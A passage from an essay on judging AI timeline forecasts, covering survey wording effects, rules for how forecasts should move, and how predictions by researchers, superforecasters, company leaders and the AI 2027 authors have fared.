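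Finally, the reader should be able to *explain why two forecasters with the same data differ*. Lifland and Kokotajlo had the same evidence and the same model. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found, and partly because a shortage of training data might slow progress. Kokotajlo's intuition favored an earlier date. After the progress of the previous five years, he found it hard to believe that an automated coder was more than five years off, and such intuitions had served him well. He mostly relied on the model but gave his intuition some weight.

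*Epistemic deference* mentions a harder version of this last test, the "Ideological Turing Test", which a person passes by arguing for a position so well that its supporters mistake them for a fellow supporter. Someone could pass all of these tests and still use Lifland's date unchanged, because the tests measure understanding and don't require disagreeing with anyone.

### Time, overconfidence and borrowed arguments

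The obvious objection is that this takes too long. In *Minimal-trust investigations*, Karnofsky describes checking, as thoroughly as he could, the single claim that insecticide-treated bed nets are a cheap way to prevent malaria. He read the standard review and many of the studies behind it. In some trials, staff had visited homes daily or weekly to make sure people used the nets, which modern charities don't do. The latest trial had ended in 2001, and none had tested the long-lasting nets now in use. He and his colleagues then searched for data on usage and insecticide resistance, and went to see nets being handed out. He ended up close to the usual conclusion, but with more doubts. He estimates that 99% of what he believes still rests on trust.

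People who have tried to form their own views on AI disagree about how long it takes. The newcomer of March 2026 felt sure that learning the material wouldn't take long. A safety researcher said he was still very confused after more than a year of full-time work, and compared the task to a PhD. They probably have different goals. Arguing with specialists as an equal takes years, but an educated reader could probably pass the five tests for one well-documented forecast in a few days.

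Karnofsky also has a shortcut, which is to study a small part of a subject in depth, look for people who reason well about that part, and trust them on the rest. For AI timelines, the small part might be whether the tasks used to measure time horizons resemble real work. He warns that a novice may misunderstand even that part, and that a good expert may never have looked at it closely. *Epistemic deference* suggests choosing the part at random, which would at least keep readers from checking only the parts they already have opinions about.

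Overconfidence is a more serious worry. *Do Your Own Research* (Ballantyne, Celniker and Dunning, 2022) describes an experiment in which volunteers acted as doctors, deciding who was ill from symptoms that were helpful but never conclusive. They began cautiously, but after a few diagnoses their confidence rose far above their accuracy, which the experimenters called the "beginner's bubble". Beginners quickly form a theory from very little data, and only further feedback makes them more modest. More study doesn't reliably help. For example, amateur mathematicians have spent decades trying to divide any given angle into three equal parts with only a compass and straightedge, long after a nineteenth-century proof that it can't be done.

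AI timelines are a bad subject for a beginner in this respect, because feedback on the date may take decades. Ballantyne and colleagues still support inquiry by laypeople, but they recommend "humble inquiry", in which people ask whether their skills fit the question and defer where they don't. The fourth test provides some quick feedback, since a reader who wrongly predicts how a forecaster will respond to news may find out within weeks. But that feedback corrects only the reader's understanding of how the forecaster thinks, and the forecaster may be wrong about timelines.

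Another difficulty is that a newcomer who reads widely will meet more arguments for early dates than for late ones, since most people who write at length about AGI do so because they think it is important and possibly near. Other subjects have the same problem. In a survey of philosophers, about 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion leaned towards theism, against 16% of all respondents, presumably in part because believers are more likely to take up the subject. A reader can partly compensate by seeking out the best case for long timelines, but cannot look up objections that sceptics never wrote down. This isn't a reason to defer to experts instead, because experts on AI timelines are self-selected in the same way.

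Readers can also mistake a repeated argument for an independent view. An expert says that AGI is ten years away and gives three technical reasons. The reader feels they have weighed the reasons, when they have mostly trusted the expert. If they later hear the same reasons from two more people, they may count them again. Suppose they start at a 20% chance of AGI by some year, or odds of 1 to 4, and the argument should double those odds. Counting it three times would take them to 67% instead of 33%.

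Data can mislead in the same way. When Karnofsky asked for further evidence about bed nets, people told him malaria fell wherever charities handed out nets. At least some of the figures behind this claim turned out to be estimates calculated by assuming that nets reduce malaria.

The usual remedy is to keep two estimates. An *independent impression* is what a person would believe based only on their own assessment of the arguments, and an *all-things-considered view* also takes other people's opinions into account. Someone whose own reading suggests 2035 might plan around 2042 after considering the LEAP panel's 2050. If they offer 2042 as their own impression, anyone who combines it with the panel's forecast counts the panel twice. The two estimates are difficult to keep separate because most people's impressions already include steps borrowed from others. Buck's map of steps taken on faith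 is more useful for separating them than a resolution to think independently.

### Three benefits that need different evidence

Advocates of working through the arguments tend to promise a more accurate forecast, faster updating on new evidence and better research judgement together, but a person could get one of these benefits without the others.

Showing that study makes dates *more accurate* would require comparing people who had studied the forecasts with people who had copied a pooled forecast, and scoring both groups on questions that have since been resolved. Nobody can do that yet for the arrival of AGI, but there are reasons to expect little improvement. The safety researcher who was still confused after a year advises others to form their own views, but he doubts that this makes them more accurate, because it is easy to find several cleverer people who have thought about the question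 for longer and average their answers.

The AI Futures Project's improved understanding seems, so far, to have made its forecast worse. Its earlier, cruder model put the superhuman coder, a milestone close to the automated coder, in 2027 or 2028, and the improved model of December 2025 gave 2032. By November 2026 the forecasters thought that even a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. This is only one case, and the event hasn't happened yet.

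Testing for *faster updating* would require dated forecasts from both groups before and after a piece of news, and a later check on who had moved in the right direction, since people who overreact also update quickly. The advantage over copying may be small when the forecaster publishes often. The AI Futures Project responded to METR's November estimate within the month, so someone who copied the project's dates was at most a few weeks behind. Understanding the arguments should help more with news that no trusted forecaster comments on.

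*Better research judgement* can be worth having even if the date is wrong. Researchers constantly decide which experiment to run or which result to pursue, and to decide well they need some idea of why the work matters. If ten good researchers hold different views and only one is right, a newcomer should give each a 10% chance of being correct. But the newcomer would probably achieve more by picking one, even at random, adopting that person's view completely and joining their work than by dividing the effort among all ten.

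To measure this benefit, someone would have to judge researchers' projects years later, without knowing which researchers had understood the arguments. More capable researchers probably both understand forecasts better and choose better projects, so a convincing study would also have to choose at random which researchers are taught the arguments.

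## Checking a forecast before its date arrives

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI, because AGI hasn't arrived and most published dates are still years away. Someone who gave even odds of AGI by 2047 may have to wait until then for a score, and it will be based on only one event.

Some faults in a forecast show long before its date arrives. Forecasters may give a different date when the question changes in a way that shouldn't matter. They may keep revising in a direction they could have foreseen, or their forecast may imply something about next year that turns out to be false. These checks can only count against a forecast, because someone could pass all of them with a date that is wrong by 30 years.

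### The same question in different words

In their 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues randomly split the respondents into two halves. One half gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. With groups this large, the two sets of answers should trace nearly the same curve. But the people who named years reached even odds after 17 years, and the people who gave probabilities reached them after 34. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such changes in wording shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years, slightly less than the 17-year gap here.

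The raw answers show the conflict more plainly. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that researchers asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving gave a median answer of 2043, 20 years away, while those asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years gave a median answer of 30%.

Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so this was not a one-off result. Nobody has established the cause. One possibility is that people asked to name the year when HLMI becomes 90% likely have to assume it will come eventually, whereas people asked for a probability can answer zero, which was the median answer for full automation of labour within ten years.

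The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is even larger, exceeding 60 years in every round of the survey. Part of it may arise because respondents first gave dates for four occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. That probably left them picturing the hardest job of all when they gave a date for full automation. Also, only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Neither difference seems big enough to justify a gap of 69 years.

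The researchers also estimated how far their own area had moved towards human-level performance since they joined it. If each area kept the same pace, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years they gave for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This supports the earlier date, but only weakly, because HLMI can't arrive until the slowest area reaches human level.

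Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one question and pools the answers. His combined median is 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That median is 26 years later than the headline date, though it is based on the same answers. Readers rarely see this difference because people who cite the survey mostly give the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited it and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the date for full automation.

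The year 2073 is a compromise between two answers that can't both be right, so it shouldn't replace 2047. The spread is more informative. For 2048, the middle half of the researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. Adamczewski adds that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that the experts disagree. That description seems to fit most respondents, since only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The rest were probably working out an answer on the spot.

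The survey therefore doesn't show whether 2047 is a better guess than 2065. Its results are more useful for comparing one year's survey with another's, since the same wording pushes both results the same way. Researchers did come to expect HLMI earlier between 2022 and 2023. Even the half who were asked for probabilities in 2023, and so gave later dates, put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the whole sample in 2022.

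### How the published medians have moved

The record starts before 2022. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an expert poll from 2012–13. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) presents the 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents and already used the current definition of HLMI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers a separate survey from late 2019 about machines that can do "every or almost every task" that humans can do.

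| Survey taken | Median for HLMI or similar | Years ahead | Median for full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2040–2050 | 27–38 | not asked |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 | not given |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

By 2023 the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence had returned to the range it was in a decade before. The median date for full automation moved 28 years later and then, in little more than a year, 48 years earlier. Some of these changes may be due to each survey having different respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* also includes results for a small panel that answered twice. The panel's median moved from 2062 to 2076, but the panel was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

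Crowd forecasts have moved earlier too. The Metaculus median for AGI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, according to Grace and colleagues.

Grace's team ran the researcher survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

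### Why forecasters shouldn't expect to change their minds

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2035, and a company will release an important new model next month. The forecaster thinks the model is equally likely to impress or disappoint. If it impresses, they will raise their forecast to 60%, and if it disappoints, they will lower it to 20%. The average of 60% and 20% is 40%, so today's forecast is consistent with these plans. If they would lower it only to 30% after a disappointment, the average would be 45%, and they should say 45% today.

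The general rule follows from the way probabilities add up. Let A be the arrival of AGI by 2035 and E a piece of news that may or may not come. Then

P(A) = P(E) × P(A if E) + P(not E) × P(A if not E)

A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A forecaster who expects to shorten their timeline next year therefore already has a reason to shorten it now.

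"Expects" here refers to the average, so a forecaster can still predict which way a forecast will probably move. Someone whose forecast is 40% might see a 90% chance of raising it to 44% and a 10% chance of lowering it to 4%, which still averages 40%. If AI mostly advances in small, steady steps but has a small chance of stalling, a careful forecaster will usually revise upwards.

A forecast's median date can move later just because time passes without AGI. Suppose AGI has the same chance h of arriving each year, and the median is ten years ahead, in 2036. Then (1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.5, so h is about 6.7%. If a year passes without AGI or any other news, the chance for each remaining year is still 6.7%, so the median is still ten years ahead, which is now 2037.

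This doesn't break the rule, because the rule concerns the probability of arrival by a fixed date. The chance of AGI by 2036 starts at 50%. There is a 6.7% chance that AGI arrives in the first year, which would raise the probability to 100%, and a 93.3% chance that it doesn't, which would lower the probability to about 46%. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 50%.

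How far the median should move depends on how likely the forecaster thought AGI was to arrive in the year that has passed. Someone who was certain that AGI wouldn't come before 2040 learns nothing from its absence in 2027 and should keep the same median.

The median survey date for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. But six years without HLMI should have pushed it later, by as much as six years if the yearly chance was constant, so other news must have roughly cancelled the effect of waiting. Between 2022 and 2023, waiting could have added about a year, but the date moved 13 years earlier.

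### When drift is a sign of a mistake

Forecasters can reason well and still keep moving their dates earlier. If AGI arrives in 2030, everyone who gave it a 20% chance of arriving by then will have had to raise that estimate to 100%, including those who reasoned perfectly.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test that measures how much a probability moves, regardless of direction. Total movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty at any moment is p(1 − p), where p is the probability, so it is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If the forecaster follows the rule, total movement equals, on average, the fall in uncertainty.

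To see why, let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's, with the average of q equal to p. The average of (q − p)² is then the average of q² minus p². Uncertainty is p − p² today and q − q² tomorrow, so its average fall is (p − p²) − (p − average of q²), which also equals the average of q² minus p².

If three forecasters each start at a 20% probability of AGI by 2030 and it arrives by then, each forecaster's uncertainty falls from 0.16 to zero, so the movement in each forecast should be around 0.16.

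| Path of the probability | Movement | Compared with the expected 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 60%, 80%, 100% | 0.16 | equal |
| 20%, 60%, 20%, 60%, 100% | 0.64 | four times as much |
| 20%, then up by 10 points at a time to 100% | 0.08 | half as much |

The forecaster who climbed 20 points at a time satisfies the equality exactly, even though every revision went the same way. The one who swung back and forth probably overreacted to news, and the one who climbed 10 points at a time probably reacted too slowly. The equality holds only on average, so a good forecaster can miss it on any single question. A fair test needs many unrelated questions, so revisions to an AGI forecast alone are not enough.

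Adding more forecasters doesn't solve this problem, since they all respond to the same events. Sarma and colleagues think the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. But the people behind these forecasts watched the same AI systems come out, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked from separate information.

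Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, describes how reasonable drift can happen. In early 2025, AI was improving faster than it had before 2024, and it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the two trends. That was sensible at the time, but the faster trend continued and his forecasts proved too slow. He also admits that he made a mistake in not fully appreciating that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Anyone who had noticed that mistake in 2025 could have predicted which way he would later revise his forecasts.

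The AI Futures Project's forecasts seem to have swung back and forth more than they drifted in one direction. Its December 2025 model put the automation of coding several years later than before, but during 2026 Kokotajlo's median moved earlier again, from late 2029 to November 2027. The project subtitled its November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

Under Augenblick and Rabin's test, a reversal like this is stronger evidence against a forecaster than a steady move, though one reversal is still weak evidence. The forecasters' confidence before the last move is at least as worrying. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they felt "somewhat more confident", partly because three methods of predicting when the automated coder would arrive gave similar dates. Less than three months later, they made their largest revision of the year.

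A reader can apply the rule by asking a forecaster what date they expect to give a year from now. "Probably a little earlier, with a small chance of much later" is a coherent answer. If they expect an earlier date without that chance of a much later one, they should explain why they haven't moved their date already. Likewise, a reader who is confident that the next survey of AI researchers will give an earlier date should not be planning around 2047 today.

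### What a forecast says about the next two years

Readers can often check the reasoning behind a forecast early, even though they can't check a bare date such as 2034 until that year. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, and that the gain over normal speed was doubling every five months. If he is right, they should be working at about three times normal speed by mid-January 2027 and five times by mid-June. If they are still only twice as fast in summer 2027, that will count strongly against his reasoning well before his forecast date arrives.

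A correct prediction only helps us choose between forecasters if they expected different things. The AI Futures Project reports that participants in the 2025 AI Digest survey, who forecast that year's AI progress, were about right on benchmark scores. Their median for HLMI was 2030. Someone who expects HLMI in 2050 could have predicted the same scores, so this accuracy doesn't show that 2030 is about right too. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the survey was meant to track something like an "AI 2027 worldview", in which automated AI research causes a surge in AI's abilities. Benchmark scores from before the surge are a poor test of that idea. Measurements of how fast AI research is going, like METR's in November, test it much more directly.

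People with long timelines rarely predict anything for the near term except that nothing dramatic will happen, but they can still name what would surprise them. Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that should make planners reconsider a long timeline: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and the automation of more than half of AI research. A forecaster who says 2060 and wouldn't revise that date after seeing either sign should be able to say what evidence would change their mind.

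A late forecast can fail on any day, as the 2054 date for mathematics did, but evidence against an early forecast builds up gradually as time passes without the predicted event. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that there would still be no automated coder at the end of April 2030, and Lifland gave just under 50%. If there is still none by then, a reader who had trusted them equally should favour Lifland's forecast by almost five to one.

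Even that comparison is limited, because both forecasts assume that nobody slows development. If governments restrict AI development in 2028 and no automated coder exists in 2030, that will be much weaker evidence about either forecaster, and a grader will have to judge how much of the delay the restrictions caused.

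## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Since the 1950s, people have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Armstrong and Sotala studied 95 of these predictions in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if it was a range. In 34 of the 95, that year was 16 to 25 years after the prediction. Fifteen of the dates had already passed without human-level AI, and those failed predictions showed much the same pattern as the rest. If people say "about twenty years" in every decade, their answers contain little information about AI.

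The paper's better-known finding, that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's, was an error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces it to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how someone had arrived at a date. Armstrong and Sotala took the column to show who was an expert, so the inventor Ray Kurzweil and several others counted as experts for one prediction and as non-experts for another. When Armstrong regrouped the data by occupation, 54% of the dates from people working on AGI were 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. People who think AGI is near are presumably more likely to work on it.

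Past forecasts of human-level AI can't show whether forecasters tend to be too early or too late, because the only ones proven wrong so far are those that named a year that has passed. A forecast of 2100 may be just as wrong, but nobody can check it yet. Smaller milestones are a fairer test, since AI can reach them earlier or later than forecast.

### The same 32 milestones, six years apart

The 2016 survey of AI researchers asked about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a history essay. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked the answers soon after ChatGPT appeared and found them about right. AI had reached six milestones earlier than the median answer and was late for another six. The outcome fell outside the researchers' 90% confidence range only once, when AI failed to master the video game Angry Birds. The researchers had predicted that AI would write a good high-school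 history essay in 2023, and Alexander thinks it did.

Grace's team repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, and the new answers were far less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than the median answer, eight of them outside the 90% range, and none came late. Some of the nine had already happened before the survey. For instance, an AI had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the respondents expected this in 2027. They may have thought it was a trick question. That can't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey, which they had put four to ten years away.

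Alexander suspects that respondents choose a distance that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. Someone who calls every fairly hard task "about six years away" would have been right in 2016 about a task that AI mastered in 2022, but wrong about the same task when asked again in summer 2022. Between the two surveys, the date of the typical milestone moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to the same year, and would have moved six years if they had kept to the same distance, so luck probably explains part of the 2016 success. The researchers' 2016 median date for AI proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals was 2066, which looks much less accurate now than when Alexander checked the forecasts.

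### Famous problems in mathematics

Armstrong and Sotala used the solution of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of an event whose date nobody could predict. They argued that people can estimate how long steady work will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. The 2054 median from the December 2024 survey of AI researchers was for solving an open problem of this kind, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis.

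AI solved two of the Millennium Prize problems in the autumn of 2026. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that about 10,000 AI agents had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, in 88 hours. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked on with the company's AI, Claude. The community around the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The researchers had given their median forecast less than two years earlier, and it was 28 years too late.

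Specialist forecasters did little better. Todd gave a 7% chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, the top human and AI superforecasters gave it a 5% chance of happening that year. If the event counts, a 5% forecast has a Brier score of (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1.

A few people expected AI to solve a Millennium problem. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. His timing was right to within a few months, though OpenAI solved one first. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also predicted such a result in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025. He was less than a year early,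 but his forecast counts simply as wrong if it is scored only on whether this happened in 2025.

The exact terms of a question can matter as much to a forecast as whether AI can do the mathematics. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The experts and the superforecasters both gave about 20% for 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, which requires publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, therefore gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030.

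Under those terms, the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. Mayland's forecast took the rules into account and will get a nearly perfect score. Even the 2030 question could resolve either way, because the Clay institute took seven years to accept the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem that people solved without AI. It would therefore be unfair to count LEAP's 20% as a failure to foresee AI's progress. The 5% forecast may not be a failure either, since Alexander doesn't give the question's terms, and if they included the two-year rule, even 5% was too high. The 2054 median was off by 28 years, and a delay of a few years in accepting proofs explains little of that error.

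### What forecasting panels got right and wrong

Earlier panels also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts about threats to humanity from 169 superforecasters and experts, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for four questions about AI, covering three benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts had given them 24.6%. For the Olympiad gold, which AI achieved in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

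These forecasters overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air by 2024, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the domain experts' was 60 times too high. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and even the group's median didn't clearly beat it.

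Crowds have had some success forecasting AI, but less than on questions in general. The forecaster Vasco Grilo, whose figures Alexander cites, compared Metaculus's crowd forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened. The crowd's score was better than the formula's by 1.25 on 1,373 questions of all kinds and by 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI, though the AI questions may have been harder.

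The next table shows how forecasts for 2025 and 2026 have fared.

| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When AI will solve a problem such as a Millennium problem | AI researchers, Dec 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 | Todd |
| Whether AI will solve a Millennium problem in 2026 | Superforecasters, summer 2026 | 5% | Solved in September | Alexander |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Benjamin Todd, on the LEAP panel | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
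| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | LEAP experts, Nov–Dec 2025 | 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Length of task AI completes with 80% success, end of 2026 | Most of the LEAP panel | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 | Todd |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
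| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most of the LEAP panel | 4% | 5.7% | Todd |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult programming. Todd's forecast of 32% on FrontierMath was too low, and most of the panel's forecasts were even lower. He had expected AI to reach 97% only in 2030.

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030 as 33%, a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached almost as soon as they had answered. But one reader of that post points out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 solved two more than they had together.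 Todd puts the score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would make the panel's error larger.

From these and other results, Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most over the past 18 months, and that AI experts underestimated it less.

The 421 participants in the 2025 AI Digest survey came closer. Most were early in their careers and expected advanced AI soon. Epoch AI compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year.

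| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
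| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The participants' forecasts were too low on the benchmarks for hacking and computer use, too high on the one for fixing software bugs, and almost exactly right on two others. Their revenue forecast was the least accurate. It started from a figure that was partly out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that even a correct figure would have led to a forecast of about $19 billion at most. The participants also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of AI's help with biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did.

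Extending a trend sometimes worked well. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues extended a trend to estimate when AI would match superforecasters. Their estimate was late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had probably matched superforecasters by July 2026, slightly earlier than estimated and well within the range.

### Company leaders

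In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, judges this false "in the relevant sense", because a count of lines doesn't show how much of the work AI does. In 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Taylor rates this mostly false.

Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He estimates that a reader would have done well by treating their forecasts for the next six months as forecasts for the next six to 18 months. By that rule, Amodei's prediction about code had until September 2026 to come true.

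Todd worked out the rule after seeing the results, and it becomes much less useful over longer periods. In 2025, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. If such forecasts can also take up to three times as long as stated to come true, powerful AI could arrive at any time up to about 2031. Readers would then learn little more from the company's forecast than from the other short timelines.

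### How *AI 2027* has scored so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) use the dated figures in *AI 2027*, a scenario they co-wrote, to compare the pace of actual AI progress with the scenario's. They express the result as a multiplier, where 1 means progress is exactly on the scenario's pace and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation is a simple example. In the scenario, published in April 2025, a leading company is worth $500 billion by June, and OpenAI was worth that much in October. Two months of progress in the scenario took about six in reality, so the multiplier for this item would be roughly a third.

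OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion in the *AI 2027* scenario. The best SWE-bench Verified score was 74.5% in mid-2025, far below the forecast of 85%. For AI's time horizon on coding tasks, the grade depends heavily on which curve is used for comparison. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecasters' model at *AI 2027*'s speed, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error.

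Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions by category, combined the results and got multipliers from 0.58 to 0.66, which they summarised as about 65%. When they gave every prediction equal weight, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but they preferred the lower figures.

In the scenario, AI automates all coding about 21 months after publication and reaches superintelligence after about 33 months. At 65% of that pace, these milestones would take 21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months and 33 / 0.65 ≈ 51 months, which puts them in late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo published these dates, then moved them to mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down.

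In July 2026 they added a note raising the estimate to about 75%, which they attributed to new data. In August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. If they graded both periods in the same way, progress must have been much faster in 2026 than in 2025. Nine months at 65% of the scenario's pace would have covered 5.9 months of the scenario by the end of 2025. An overall pace of 80%, the middle of the August range, would have covered 13.2 months of it in the 16.5 months to mid-August. The first 7.5 months of 2026 would then account for 7.3 months of the scenario, which is almost exactly the scenario's pace. The ends of the August range would mean about 0.8 and 1.2 times that pace.

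Revenue is one reason to believe in the faster pace. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

The most important item for the scenario's argument is how much AI speeds up AI research. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo judged this speed-up to be behind the scenario's schedule, but in November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings that it was five months ahead. Both grades rest on rough estimates. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were anything from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. The forecasters are also grading themselves, though they have published a spreadsheet so others can check individual items.

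### Kokotajlo's forecast from 2021

Kokotajlo had already written a similar scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, alone at a weekend workshop in 2021. It describes each year up to 2026. Nardo (2026) reviews the scenario's claims in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and finds that the technical ones mostly held up, but the political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

Kokotajlo predicted that programs for completing text would become chatbots, then reason by writing notes to themselves, and then work as agents. His estimate that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations was close. He was also right that AI companies would earn enough by 2023 to pay for training runs costing over $100 million. But he expected a great surge of AI propaganda, censorship by AI and an internet split into separate ideological zones. He also expected AI to become good at changing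 people's political views, and now says he was "probably just wrong" about that.

So far, *AI 2027* has also done better on technology than on politics. Nardo considers its technical forecasts roughly on track, but it predicted that China would bring its AI companies together under central control by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo thinks forecasters did well on technology because they took steady trends on graphs seriously, however strange the results sounded, and that politics offers no such graphs. This matters for AI timelines because most of them rest on a political assumption, that no government or company will deliberately slow development.

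The 2021 essay also gets attention now because so much of it came true. Readers have less reason to revisit equally detailed scenarios that failed, so its success is stronger evidence that Kokotajlo forecasts well than that detailed scenarios are usually reliable.

### Where slower forecasts were right

Some forecasts of slow progress have been accurate. Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any. In 2025 one enthusiast predicted that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement, but it didn't. Gary Marcus correctly predicted that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would manage more than four of the tasks on a list he and the researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on.

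These successes don't much favour people with long timelines, because many people with short timelines expected the same things. Someone who thinks AI will automate research in 2028 has no reason to expect mass unemployment in 2026.

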